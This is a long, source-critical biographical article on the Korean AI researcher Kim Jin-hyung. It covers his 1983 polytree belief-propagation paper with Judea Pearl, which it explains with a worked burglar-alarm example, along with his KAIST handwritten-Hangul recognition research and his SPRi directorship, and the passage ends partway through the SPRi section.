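# Kim Jin-hyung: a career in Korean artificial intelligence, from KIST and UCLA to KAIST and SPRi

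## Who Kim Jin-hyung is and how his career is documented

Kim Jin-hyung (김진형, born 27 March 1949), who publishes in English as Jin H. Kim, is a South Korean computer scientist and an emeritus professor at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. He counts among the first generation of Korean researchers in artificial intelligence mainly because in 1985, after doctoral study and industrial research in the United States, he began to run an AI laboratory at KAIST and led the founding of an AI research group within the Korea Information Science Society, an association of computer scientists. He was the group's first chair. These facts and his birth date come from a short biography that Kim reproduced in *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* (2026), a KAIST lecture on what universities are for as artificial general intelligence approaches.

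"First generation" is an interpretation of those dates, and Kim has used the phrase about himself in a slightly different sense. In *새로운 패러다임의 변화에 선제적으로 대응하길*, an interview in the monthly magazine of the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi), he introduces himself as a first-generation software developer and only later adds that he has spent his life researching and teaching AI. SPRi is a public body, and Kim was its first director.

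### Posts and dates

Kim started as a programmer in a state institute, took a doctorate in California, did research for an American company and then taught for almost three decades. He moved into software policy and university administration late in his career. The biography in the 2026 slides covers his career up to KAIST. His later posts appear in the SPRi interview and on the title page of an earlier talk, *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할* (Kim, 2019), about what SPRi should do in the age of AI.

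| Dates | Post | Standing of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| From 1973 | Software developer, Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) | Start: stated only by Kim. End: not found |
| Before 1985 | Doctoral student of Judea Pearl, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Years not found |
| Before 1985 | AI researcher, Hughes Research Laboratories, United States | Years not found |
| 1985–2014 | Head of the AI laboratory, KAIST | Stated only by Kim |
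| From 1985 | First chair, AI research group, Korea Information Science Society | Start: stated only by Kim. End: not found |
| 1992 | Organising chair, second Pacific Rim conference on AI, Seoul | Stated only by Kim |
| 2005 | General chair, international conference on document recognition, Seoul | Stated only by Kim |
| During the KAIST years | Department head; director of the Center for AI Research (CAIR); dean of the software graduate school | Years not found |
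| Over by April 2019 | First director, SPRi | Post confirmed by SPRi. Start and end not found |
| In post in April 2019 | Head of the Korean AI research institute (AIRI) | Stated only by Kim. Start and end not found |
| In post in 2022 or later | President, Incheon Jaeneung University | Post confirmed by SPRi. Start and end not found |
| By April 2019 to the present | Emeritus professor, KAIST | Stated by Kim in 2019 and 2026; KAIST publishes the 2026 slides. Start not found |

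Every exact year of appointment in the table comes from Kim himself. SPRi confirms two of the posts, but its interview with him is undated. Kim quotes South Korea's 2022 competitiveness rankings in it, so it dates from 2022 or later.

Kim's career is least well documented from 1973 to 1985. His biography gives the order in which he was at KIST, UCLA and Hughes during those years, but not the dates he moved between them. A 1983 paper he wrote with Pearl provides one date within the period. The biography begins with KIST, in the year he turned 24, and includes nothing about his schooling or a first degree.

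The case for placing Kim in the first generation rests on the 1985 date, which comes from Kim himself. This is a minor weakness, because a learned society can check who first chaired one of its groups, and conferences of the kind he organised in 1992 and 2005 normally print their organisers' names in the proceedings. Claims that are so easy to check are unlikely to be invented. Another claim in the biography is that Kim helped to turn early Korean AI research towards the computer processing of Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and of the Korean language. This is harder to check because it is a judgement about influence.

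### KIST, KAIST and software work in the 1970s

KIST and KAIST are easily confused. KIST is a state research institute that hired Kim to write software. KAIST is a university, where he taught and supervised graduate students. For a time the two were a single organisation. According to a chronology in KAIST's *2009 Annual Report* (2009), KIST separated from KAIST in 1989, the same year KAIST merged with another college, KIT, and moved to the city of Daejeon. So when Kim arrived at KAIST in 1985, KIST was probably part of it. In documents from before the split, "KAIST" does not necessarily mean the university in its present form.

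In the SPRi interview, Kim says that South Korea had nothing one could call a software industry in 1973, because software came free with the computers that customers bought. The most ambitious work he recalls was at large companies, which installed computers and then tried to write their own programs for business administration.

Because software was bundled free with computers, customers did not expect to pay for it and nobody could make a living selling it. A programmer had to work for an organisation that owned a computer and needed something done with it, such as a state research institute. Kim describes programming as a calling he has followed since that decade. He believed that South Korea could be good at software, though he now says he had little basis for believing it.

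Kim says that in the 1980s personal computers turned software into a product and then into a large industry abroad, but people in South Korea did not come to see programs as something to pay for. Some young developers tried to sell their work anyway, he says, and lost heart when the whole country used pirated copies.

Kim was at KIST from 1973, so his account of the bundled-software years is first-hand at the start, but without a date for his departure from KIST, it is unclear how far into the decade this remains true. By the early 1980s he was in the United States for at least part of the time. His account of the Korean market in those years may rely partly on colleagues and, later, on his students, several of whom went into the software business and left it in distress.

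Besides programmers, companies and ministries of the period needed keypunch operators to type data onto punched cards. The historian Heewon Kim has written about these operators in an article that JBNU's *Kim, Hee Won* lists under the title "Vanguard of National Development". Its subtitle indicates that it is a study of gender in early South Korean computing. Kim Jin-hyung's recollections are those of a developer and do not mention the keypunch operators.

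He then earned a doctorate in computer science at UCLA under Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, diagrams that link causes to effects and attach probabilities to the links. He went on to work on AI at Hughes Research Laboratories and moved to KAIST in 1985. The professor who chaired KAIST's computer science division from 1985 to 1987 had also earned a doctorate at UCLA and worked in the United States, according to a CV at the Internet Hall of Fame.

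### Papers, institutions and memory

Research papers are the most reliable evidence for a career like this one. A paper has a date, co-authors and usually an affiliation, and it records what its author thought at the time, including anything he would later put differently. Papers are nearly useless on other points, such as why he changed jobs or whether he ran a department well.

Institutional records are better for posts, budgets and numbers of graduates. They can also show that Kim was not the only person working in his field. KAIST's electrical engineering department lists a two-dimensional optical neural network by a Professor S.-Y. Shin in its chronology for 1988, so work on neural networks was going on at KAIST outside Kim's laboratory. But institutions also promote themselves. The heading "World-Leading EE Department" appears a few lines above that chronology, and such descriptions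 call for more caution than the dates.

Kim's own later testimony covers the motives, working conditions and disappointments that the other records leave out. It is also the record most exposed to hindsight. In the interview, he discusses events up to fifty years old with the magazine of an institute he once led, and he ends by cheering the institute on. But he is also critical. He regrets that SPRi began as an appendage of another agency, and when he mentions a foreign ranking that put South Korea fifth in the world in AI for 2021, he adds that it probably overrates the country. These remarks deserve more trust than the compliments around them because they don't flatter his own side.

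### A biography written for a chatbot

The biography in the 2026 slides is the fullest short account of Kim's life. Kim used it to demonstrate that a language model can learn a task from material placed in the prompt. He first asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for a *samhaengsi*, a Korean acrostic in which each line begins with one syllable of a name. Without any information about him, the model produced a verse describing Kim Jin-hyung as a poet who moves his readers and makes them laugh every day, and the lines did not begin with the right syllables. When Kim supplied the biography and asked again, the model produced a correctly formed acrostic about a professor of AI.

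The text on the slide is usable as a source because it was the input to a chatbot, not its output. It is written in the third person, like an encyclopaedia entry, with his name in Chinese characters and an open dash after the birth date. The slide lists no author, and Kim may have written the text or copied it from a reference work. Either way, he chose it, introduced it with words to the effect of "this is who Kim Jin-hyung is", and showed it to an audience at the university where he had taught for 29 years, so it counts as his own account. He would have noticed a wrong employer or supervisor, but he had less reason to question a generous phrase or the round figure of about 100 master's and doctoral graduates from his laboratory. The text breaks off in an ellipsis, which may be why SPRi and his later posts are missing.

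When asked for another acrostic on "Long live Kim Jin-hyung", the model ended by calling him a great scholar recognised by the whole world. The biography in its input was accurate, but nothing in it supports that claim. The model exaggerated, as the genre invites.

A later slide shows a worse case, an answer about Kim that Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, produced on 13 May 2023. The answer described him as a pioneer of AI in South Korea who had taught many of its researchers, and falsely reported that he had died in December 2022. Nearly three years later, Kim used it to illustrate hallucination, the tendency of language models to generate false statements with confidence. He comments on the slide that people are easily taken in because the models talk so naturally.

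The Bard answer is dangerous as a source because it mixes accurate and false claims. Its remark about his students agrees with Kim's own account, and a reader who had checked that much might well have trusted the rest. It even gives a month for his death, a detail that usually suggests research. Its use of the word "pioneer" is therefore worthless as evidence, even though the word may suit him. On the same slide, Kim cites a 2023 test of ChatGPT on medical questions in which 41 of the 59 references in its answers were completely fabricated. Since a machine-written biography of Kim would need checking line by line against the original records, footnotes included, a researcher may as well start from those records.

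### One name, several professors

His name is 김진형 in Korean and 金鎭衡 in Chinese characters. English-language sources may write it as Kim Jin-hyung, Jin-Hyung Kim or Jin Hyung Kim, and his research papers use Jin H. Kim. Kim is the most common surname in South Korea, and KAIST has employed many professors named Kim, some of whom work on AI.

The closest match in spelling is Jin-Hoon Kim, an assistant professor who builds artificial neurons from nanomaterials and runs a hardware AI laboratory, according to KAIST's *Jin-Hoon Kim*. Either man's name could be abbreviated as "Jin H. Kim". Readers can tell the two men apart by date, because Jin-Hoon Kim received his doctorate in 2020, six years after Kim Jin-hyung stopped running his own laboratory.

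Kim Jong-Hwan is harder to distinguish from Kim Jin-hyung. He has been a professor at KAIST since 1988, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kim Jong Hwan*, and works on robot intelligence. He is also known as the father of robot football. For more than 25 years, KAIST had two professors in or close to AI whom a bibliography could list as J. H. Kim, so a reader has to tell them apart by department, co-authors and subject.

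Kee-Eung Kim's field overlaps with Kim Jin-hyung's. KAIST lists Kee-Eung Kim as head of an Artificial Intelligence and Probabilistic Reasoning Lab, and Kim Jin-hyung worked on probabilistic reasoning with Pearl. Kee-Eung Kim received his doctorate from Brown University in 2001, so he is very unlikely to be the Kim at KAIST on a probabilistic reasoning paper from the 1980s or 1990s.

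## Research papers from UCLA and Hughes: reasoning with uncertain evidence

Kim appears in histories of artificial intelligence mainly because of a four-page conference paper from August 1983. In *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, Kim and Pearl worked out how a program can revise its probabilities by passing messages only between neighbouring variables, even when an observation has several possible causes. Most researchers now call the method belief propagation.

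At the time, probability was out of favour among builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. A full table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, and Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, remembers researchers dismissing probability for this reason. Many systems instead used improvised scores, such as the "certainty factors" of the medical program MYCIN.

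Pearl complained that the rival schemes could not properly combine two directions of reasoning. A doctor, for example, reasons from a disease to the symptoms it should produce, and also from the symptoms back to the disease. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in *Questions and Answers*, quotes Pearl recalling that the psychologist David Rumelhart's 1976 paper on reading led him to look for a purely probabilistic method that could do both, with the work divided among many simple units. The research programme was therefore Pearl's, and he had begun it before he and Kim published together.

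### Mr Holmes and the burglar alarm

By 1982 Pearl had a working method, but only for trees, in which each variable has at most one direct cause. An alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake could set off fits in a tree only if the two causes are merged into a single variable whose states are the possible explanations. Leaving out "both" as a state makes the causes mutually exclusive, while including every combination doubles the number of states with each new cause. Kim and Pearl also thought that merging misrepresented human reasoning, because people weigh burglary and earthquake separately and draw on different knowledge about each.

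Their example is now standard in textbooks. Mr Holmes gets a call from his neighbour, who has heard a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's home. Preparing to rush back, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, yet the news makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

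In a Bayesian network for such a story, each variable has a table giving the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Its parents are its direct causes, the variables whose arrows point to it. Kim and Pearl used the name Generalized Chow Tree for a network in which a variable may have several parents but there is at most one path between any two variables, regardless of the arrows' direction. Later writers call it a polytree or a singly connected network.

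The network for Holmes's situation has five variables. Arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to the neighbour's call, and from the earthquake to the radio report. If all five variables are yes-or-no, the network needs ten probabilities, compared with 31 for a full joint probability table.

Pointing the arrows from cause to effect makes the probabilities easier to estimate. The probability of an alarm given a burglary depends mostly on the alarm, so someone who knows the device can estimate it. The probability of a burglary given an alarm also depends on how common burglaries are.

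### Two messages on every link

Each arrow carries two messages, one in each direction. Along the arrow from burglary to alarm, burglary sends a causal message, π (pi), which is the probability of each of its states given all the evidence on its own side of the arrow. The alarm sends back a diagnostic message, λ (lambda), which is the probability of the evidence on the alarm's side under each state of burglary. Belief in burglary is proportional to the product of the two:

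BEL(burglary) = α × π(burglary) × λ(burglary)

The constant α makes the beliefs add up to one. This is Bayes' theorem, with π in place of the prior probability and λ in place of the likelihood. The values of λ need not add up to one, because only their ratio matters.

To compute λ, the alarm has to take the other possible cause into account:

λ(burglary) = Σ π(earthquake) × λ(alarm) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake)

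The sum runs over the states of earthquake and alarm. λ(alarm) stands for the evidence from below, such as the neighbour's call. Explaining away happens because π(earthquake) is in the formula, so a change in belief about the earthquake changes what the alarm implies about a burglary.

Kim and Pearl give no figures for the story, so suppose for illustration that the probability of a burglary is 0.01 and that of an earthquake is 0.02. The alarm goes off with probability 0.9 if there is only a burglary, 0.3 if only an earthquake, 0.93 if both and 0.001 if neither. Suppose also, for now, that Holmes knows for certain that the alarm is ringing.

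| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of this combination | Probability of alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.0098 | 0.9 | 0.008820 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.93 | 0.000186 |
| No | Yes | 0.0198 | 0.3 | 0.005940 |
| No | No | 0.9702 | 0.001 | 0.000970 |

The products add up to about 0.0159, and the two rows with a burglary contribute 0.0090 of that. The alarm has raised the probability of a burglary from 1% to about 57%, and the probability of an earthquake from 2% to about 38%.

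Passing messages gives the same result without listing every combination. The λ message from alarm to burglary is 0.9006 for "yes" and 0.00698 for "no", a ratio of about 129 to 1. Multiplying these values by the prior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 and normalizing again gives a 57% probability of burglary.

If the radio report then makes the earthquake certain, the alarm's λ message to burglary becomes 0.93 for a burglary and 0.3 for no burglary. That ratio is only about 3 to 1, so the probability of a burglary falls to about 3%. It remains above the original 1% because even during an earthquake the alarm is more likely to ring if there is also a burglar.

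If nobody had reported the alarm, the earthquake would have had no effect on burglary. With no evidence from below, the alarm's λ is the same for both states of burglary, and the probability of burglary stays at 1%. Kim and Pearl call this a pleasing property, since otherwise a belief could gain support from other beliefs without any observation.

Holmes has only his neighbour's word that the alarm is ringing, but the program can use the same formula for this second-hand evidence. If her call is, say, 50 times as likely when the alarm is ringing as when it is silent, the probability of a burglary rises to about 25% instead of 57%.

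### Why updating stops, and where it fails

Keeping π and λ separate prevents circular reasoning, in which the alarm makes a burglary more likely, the likelier burglary makes an alarm more likely, and so on. On any link, π depends only on evidence from one side and λ only on evidence from the other, so a change in one doesn't affect the other. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, a much longer account of the method, Pearl (1986) warns against using a neighbour's whole updated belief as a new prior, because part of that belief may have come from the variable being updated, and the same evidence would then be counted twice.

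New evidence therefore moves outwards and stops at the edge of the network. The radio report changes the λ sent to earthquake, then the π from earthquake to alarm, then the λ from alarm to burglary, where the chain ends. The alarm sends nothing new back to earthquake. The chain's three steps equal the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the longest path between any two variables. If the variables update in parallel, no piece of evidence needs more steps than the diameter to spread through the network.

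The argument fails when there is a second path. Suppose looters take advantage of earthquakes, so an arrow also runs from earthquake to burglary. News of an earthquake then reaches burglary both directly and through the alarm, and the product rule treats the two messages as independent even though they rest on the same evidence. Pearl (1985) wrote in *Bayesian Networks* that messages in such a network would circulate around the loop indefinitely and most probably never settle on a coherent answer.

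In a footnote, Kim and Pearl suggest removing loops systematically, for instance by ignoring the least informative link. The method can then be used again, but on a network that omits something its builder believed. Pearl's 1985 paper describes an exact alternative called conditioning. In the looting example, the program would pass the messages once assuming an earthquake and once assuming none, then take a weighted average of the two results. But the number of runs doubles with every yes-or-no variable needed to break the loops.

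According to Adnan Darwiche's history of the subject, *Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the jointree algorithm of 1988 was the first method widely used on networks with loops. It groups variables into clusters that form a tree and passes messages between the clusters, much as Kim and Pearl's method did between single variables. It becomes slow when the clusters are large. Pearl notes in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

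Ignoring the loops did less harm than the 1985 paper suggests. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Pearl recalled conjecturing that the mind ignores them, with each unit behaving as if it were part of a polytree. His 2014 survey lists belief propagation among the approximate methods for networks where exact calculation would take too long.

### Building large tables from small ones

Networks without loops can still need very large tables. The alarm has two possible causes, so its table needs four probabilities. With ten causes it would need 1,024, far more than an expert could sensibly supply. Kim and Pearl proposed building the large table from smaller ones, each relating the effect to a single cause.

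Their first rule applies when one state of the effect dominates another. An alarm, for example, is silent only if neither cause sets it off. With pairwise probabilities of 0.9 for burglary and 0.3 for earthquake, the probability of silence when both occur is 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. The probability of ringing is therefore 0.93, the value used in the example above.

The second rule is for effects without a dominant state. It keeps only the cases in which both causes point to the same state and rescales their probabilities. For the alarm, this would compare 0.9 × 0.3 with 0.1 × 0.7 and give a probability of about 0.79, so adding an earthquake to a burglary would make the alarm *less* likely to ring. The rule is plainly wrong for alarms, though it may suit a variable whose causes act more like conflicting witnesses. Someone who knows the subject has to choose between the rules, and Kim and Pearl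 don't report testing how much either one reduces accuracy.

In his 1986 article, Pearl handles the same difficulty with standard patterns of interaction that need only about one number per cause. One is the "noisy OR gate", in which any one cause is likely to produce the effect. For a yes-or-no effect like the alarm, the 1983 dominance rule amounts to the same calculation.

### CONVINCE and the move to Hughes

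Kim completed his dissertation, *CONVINCE* ("A Conversational Inference Consolidation Engine"), in 1983. The conference paper refers readers to the dissertation for the treatment of loops and for the equations with more than two causes or two kinds of evidence. It seems that Kim worked out the general form of the method in his dissertation and that the paper presents a small case of it.

*Convince* (Kim and Pearl, 1987) describes CONVINCE, a computer program meant to help people assess a situation before making a decision. It questioned the user in a stylised form of English, directed attention to the most relevant issue and turned the answers into a network of causes and effects. It then updated the probabilities in both directions. The design was not tied to any one subject. Kim and Pearl call the system operational, so it evidently ran, but this does not show that its users made better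 decisions.

The pairwise tables were probably useful for a program of this kind, because in a conversation it is reasonable to ask how likely an alarm is if there has been a burglary, but not to ask this for a thousand combinations of causes.

According to a footnote in the 1983 paper, Kim was at Hughes Research Laboratories in Malibu, California, so he had moved there by August 1983, the year of his dissertation.

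His work at Hughes is much less clear, because his biography names no project there. The 1983 paper does not help, since it came out of Pearl's laboratory at UCLA with support from the US National Science Foundation. The 1987 article continues the subject of his dissertation and appeared after he had moved to Korea, where he later used Bayesian networks to recognise handwriting. KAIST keeps a copy of the 1983 paper in its repository, which is further evidence that the Jin H. Kim of UCLA and the KAIST professor are the same man.

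### Kim's part in the history of Bayesian networks

In 1985 Pearl cited his own 1982 paper for the method on trees, and his paper with Kim for the extension to singly connected networks (polytrees), in which a variable can have several causes rather than one. His 2014 survey divides the credit the same way. Darwiche agrees, and describes the polytree algorithm as the first exact method for its class of networks and the basis of many later ones. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

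The field has many other sources. In his survey, Pearl traces networks of this general kind back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921, and the statistician I. J. Good was drawing networks of alternative causes in 1961. Pearl had the idea of using the links as channels for messages, and Kim and Pearl say they took their basic definitions from Pearl's earlier work. The name came later, and Purcell remembers Pearl asking him in 1985 whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network". Charniak (1991) recommends Pearl's 1988 book as the best summary of the method but calls the ideas "a product of many hands".

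That book and the 1986 article before it help explain why Kim is less well known than the alarm example. Pearl was the sole author of both, and he retold the Holmes story in the article and in *Belief Propagation in Causal Polytrees*, a section of the book. The article also repeats much of the 1983 paper's reasoning. In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit a version of the example to Pearl alone and joke that he cares about earthquakes because he lives in Los Angeles. Kim was also working near Los Angeles, in Malibu, when the example appeared in print. His name comes first on the paper, but the names are also in alphabetical order, and neither man's account settles who thought of the alarm.

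## The KAIST record: an AI laboratory, its research and its graduates

Kim ran an AI laboratory in KAIST's computer science department from 1985 to 2014. He lists his research interests as Bayesian networks, neural networks and pattern recognition. Much of the laboratory's published work concerns how to make a computer read handwritten Korean. Its English name, the "Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition Lab," reflected this focus. Kim and Kim's *Ligature Modeling for Recognition of Characters Written in 3D Space*, a paper about writing in the air, lists the laboratory under that name as both authors' address.

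### The laboratory and the Center for AI Research

The laboratory was Kim's own research group, separate from the Center for AI Research (CAIR). KAIST dates CAIR to 1990 and describes it as the first centre under the national research foundation's ERC (Engineering Research Center) programme. Its first director was the late Cho Jung-wan. Kim, Yang Hyun-seung and Choi Key-sun, all from the computer science department, followed him, and Choi Ho-jin took over in June 2020.

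KAIST also calls CAIR its first organisation for AI research, although by Kim's dates his laboratory was already five years old in 1990. Both can be true if KAIST doesn't count one professor's group as an organisation. Kim probably founded the laboratory, since he began running it in the year he arrived, but he took over CAIR from an earlier director. He may have helped to plan the centre or win its funding, but he doesn't claim to have founded it.

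Kim's papers don't show when he was director of CAIR. Lee and Kim's *A Unified Network-based Approach for Online Recognition of Multi-Lingual Cursive Handwritings* lists both authors as members of the department and CAIR, so the centre's name on a paper shows only that its authors belonged to the centre.

### Why handwritten Hangul is hard for a machine

Hangul is an alphabet whose letters are grouped into syllable blocks. Each block contains an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant, with the vowel to the right of the first consonant or below it. Modern Korean has 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 27 final consonants, counting double letters and clusters. Since the final consonant is optional, there are 19 × 21 × 28, or 11,172, possible blocks. Many of them never occur in ordinary text, but collecting enough handwriting to model each common block separately would still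 take a lot of work. Modelling individual letters requires far fewer models, but the program then has to work out where one letter stops and the next begins.

In *Handwritten Hangul Recognition by Random Hypergraphs*, Kang and Kim explain why this is difficult. Hangul has little redundancy, so one small stroke can change a letter. The vowel ㅏ (a), for example, becomes ㅣ (i) without its short horizontal stroke, so a program that ignores small marks as noise will sometimes delete part of a letter. Letters also change shape to fit the others in the block. The same ink can often be divided into letters in several ways, and Kang and Kim show one handwritten character with five possible divisions, each producing a different syllable.

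They add that programs for reading printed text were already in commercial use, but most handwriting systems were generally believed to work only in the laboratory.

### Letters and the strokes between them

Kim's group worked on both online and offline handwriting recognition. In online recognition, the computer records the pen's movements as the person writes, including the order of the strokes. In offline recognition, it has only an image of the finished writing.

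The order of the strokes helps, but it also adds a complication. Someone writing 가 (ga) quickly may not lift the pen between ㄱ and ㅏ. The pen finishes the consonant near the bottom of the block and must move up and right to start the vowel, leaving a connecting line, called a ligature, that belongs to neither letter. A program built to recognize only letters must treat the ligature as part of one of them.

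Sin and Kim (1997), in *Ligature modeling for online cursive script recognition*, trained a separate hidden Markov model for each letter and each ligature, then joined the models into a network. Such models were already familiar from speech recognition. Here, each one treats the pen trace as the visible output of a series of hidden states, such as "early in the first stroke of ㄱ". Each state has probabilities for what the pen will do next and for which state will follow. A path through the network for 한 (han) passes through ㅎ, a ligature, ㅏ, another ligature and ㄴ. Lee and Kim applied the same idea to text in several languages, joining models of words and of the ligatures between words into one network.

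To read a character, the program looks for the most probable path from the start of the network to the end. It doesn't need to try every path. For each new pen observation *o* at time *t*, it calculates the best score for arriving in each state *j*:

best(*j*, *t*) = max over *i* of [best(*i*, *t* − 1) × P(*j* | *i*)] × P(*o* | *j*)

Here *i* runs over the states the pen could have been in a moment earlier. With 100 states and 50 observations, this takes at most about 500,000 small calculations, although there are 100⁵⁰ possible paths. The calculation is closely related to belief propagation on a simple chain, but takes a maximum where Kim and Pearl took a sum.

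The best path identifies the letters and shows where each begins and ends. This is the method's main attraction, because a program that cuts the trace into letters first can't recover from a bad cut. The network also rules out impossible combinations, such as a block with two initial consonants and no vowel.

Sin and Kim correctly recognised up to 93.3% of characters in unconstrained Korean handwriting, where writers did not have to write neatly or separate their letters. Even at that best rate, about one character in fifteen is wrong, which is still a lot for anyone correcting the text by hand. But each character is a block of letters, and it is right only if all its letters are right. If the errors were independent, a three-letter block would need about 97.7% accuracy on each letter to reach 93.3% overall.

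Some of Kim's students worked on correcting errors after recognition. KAIST's thesis catalogue lists a master's thesis from February 1988 on correcting a Hangul text recogniser's mistakes, and another from 1993 on using knowledge of a particular subject to correct online recognition. A program for reading postal addresses, for instance, can reject a syllable that does not complete a known place name.

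### Neural networks, then Bayesian networks

A hidden Markov model scores a pen trace piece by piece and can miss the shape of the whole letter. Cho, Kim and Kim (2000) tried to correct this in *인공신경망을 이용한 HMM 기반 온라인 한글인식 시스템의 자모 검증*, a paper on checking letters with neural networks. They gave each letter a neural network as well as a hidden Markov model. When a Markov model produced a candidate letter, the neural network used features of the letter's overall structure to estimate the probability that the candidate was right. This estimate counted towards the path's score during the search, so it could change the outcome. The method removed 38.5% of the errors on single Hangul characters.

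Three years later, Kim was applying the subject of his doctorate to handwriting. *Bayesian Network Modeling of Hangul Characters for On-line Handwriting Recognition* (Cho and Kim, 2003) models a syllable as letters, each letter as strokes and each stroke as points. Each point has a two-dimensional normal distribution, which describes where on the writing surface it is likely to fall. The arrows in the network represent how the position of one part depends on the positions of others.

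The short stroke of the vowel ㅏ should start near the middle of the long one. If someone writes the long stroke further to the right than usual, the short one should move with it, and a model of relative position accounts for this. A model that records only the direction of the pen represents ㅏ as a downward movement and a movement to the right, which are also the two parts of the consonant ㄴ.

Cho and Kim compared their system with a hidden Markov model that used pen directions. The average recognition rate rose from 92.9% to 95.7%, which cut the error rate by about two fifths. This comparison is better evidence for the method than an accuracy figure alone. The networks use the same mathematics as the burglar alarm example of 1983, but their arrows represent geometry rather than causes.

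The two men had started with handwritten digits, a much smaller problem, and there too modelling the dependencies greatly reduced the errors. VisionBib's *25.4.5 Character Recognition Systems*, a bibliography of research on reading Korean characters, lists a 2001 conference paper by them on strokes and their relationships, and a journal version from February 2004.

### Reading from an image

Kang and Kim worked on the offline problem. Their program thins the ink to a skeleton of lines and marks the ends, crossings and sharp bends. It then assembles strokes into possible letters and letters into possible syllables, and chooses the most probable syllable.

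An earlier system from the group represented letters as random graphs, which assign a probability to each feature of a letter and to the relationship between any two features. This let the system tolerate variation in handwriting, but it also accepted some very odd shapes, because a letter could score well if each part looked normal by itself. The system then had to consider a huge number of candidate letters, and the number of candidate syllables grew even faster.

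The remedy was to let the position of one point depend on several others at once. With probability tables this soon becomes impractical. The program distinguished 16 directions, so a table relating one direction to another has 256 entries, and a table relating it to three others has 65,536. Kim and Pearl had met the same problem in 1983. Kang and Kim considered the Chow–Liu tree, an established way of approximating a large table with small ones, but rejected it because it keeps only relationships between pairs. They used linear regression instead:

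*x* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + noise

The predicted position *x* is a weighted sum of the positions of *k* other points, so each additional point adds one coefficient instead of multiplying the size of a table. People still had to decide which points belonged together in each letter.

Kang and Kim tested the program on 520 characters, one for each of 520 syllables in a database called KU-1. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 93.3%, or about 26 more characters read correctly, and the time for the whole set fell from 277 seconds to 203. The 93.3% matches Sin and Kim's figure by coincidence, since the two systems had different inputs and data. Kang and Kim call the experiments preliminary. They found that some of their letter models were too loose, so the program sometimes discarded the right letter and accepted a wrong one.

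Other members of the laboratory tried to combine the online and offline approaches. A master's thesis from August 1996 deals with recovering the order of pen movements from a finished image. For writing in the air, Kim and Kim reused models of ordinary handwriting and added new ones for the ligatures, where they found the two kinds of writing differed most. Each ligature model depended on the directions in which the pen arrived and left, not on the particular characters, so a few models could cover many cases.

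Deep convolutional neural networks have since replaced this kind of method. They learn features directly from labelled images, so nobody has to define strokes or ligatures for them. *GoogLenet 기반의 딥 러닝을 이용한 향상된 한글 필기체 인식* (2018), a Korean paper on a network of this type, reports 98.64% accuracy on handwritten Hangul. The test data differ from those of Kim's group, so the figures don't measure the exact improvement.

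### About 100 graduates

Kim puts the number of graduates at about 100 but does not name them. That is three or four a year over 29 years, which is believable for a professor who supervised both master's and doctoral students.

KAIST's library catalogue names the adviser of each thesis, so it can be used to test the figure. Besides the theses already mentioned, Kim supervised *HMM네트워크를 이용한 온라인 한글 인식에서의 다중 자소 모델과 다중 특징의 적용* (1996), a master's thesis that used several models for each letter, and a 2004 doctoral thesis on finding keywords in document images. These five theses confirm that he supervised at both levels over at least sixteen years, but they are far fewer than 100. A full count would also have to allow for students who took both degrees under Kim and so wrote two theses.

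Co-authorship is weaker evidence of who graduated under Kim. Sung Jung Cho, Jahwan Kim, Kyung-Won Kang, Jay J. Lee and Dae Hwan Kim all wrote with him from KAIST addresses, but that does not show that they took degrees under him. For now, the round figure is based on Kim's own statement.

The theses are more useful for checking Kim's claim that he helped turn early Korean AI research towards the Korean language and its script. One of his students had finished a thesis on Hangul recognition by February 1988, less than three years after the year he arrived. Kim later wrote a survey of handwritten Hangul recognition with two co-authors, which appeared in a Korean journal of cognitive science. KAIST's catalogue gives its English title as "A study on Hangul recognition:KAIST approach for Hangul recognition". This is evidence that he started early and continued, but his own group's output can't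 show whether other laboratories took up the subject because of him.

### Societies, conferences and honours

By Kim's account, he was leading the Korea Information Science Society's new AI research group in the same year he came to KAIST. There may have been few other candidates in South Korea with a doctorate in AI and industrial experience.

He also says he helped found the Pacific Rim conference on AI, whose second meeting he organised in 1992. He doesn't say who the other founders were or how much of the work he did.

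His research makes it plausible that he chaired the 2005 document recognition conference in Seoul. By then he was an established contributor to the field. He and Cho had presented their work on digits at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition in 2001 and their work on Hangul at the next meeting, in Edinburgh in 2003.

Kim's biography lists no state decoration, professional prize or fellowship, but it is incomplete, so he may have received some.

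## SPRi and after: his own account, checked against the public record

In December 2013, while he was still running his laboratory at KAIST, Kim became head of SPRi, a new state institute for software policy. He explains why he wanted it in an interview with SPRi's magazine. The interview is undated, but the pages around it indicate when it appeared. It ends on page 16, and page 17 begins an interview with an industry official who answers the same opening question. SPRi's *워드 클라우드로 살펴본 SW중심사회* (2022), on page 24, looks back at the magazine's topics and announces the 100th issue for October 2022. Kim was therefore speaking in an anniversary issue, at least three and a half years after he left the institute.

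### Why software firms struggled

Kim blames piracy for the failure of early Korean software products, but he is harsher about the government. He says South Korea was proud of its electronic government while the firms that built it went bankrupt. Public buyers demanded the source code and the right to resell a program, as well as the right to use it.

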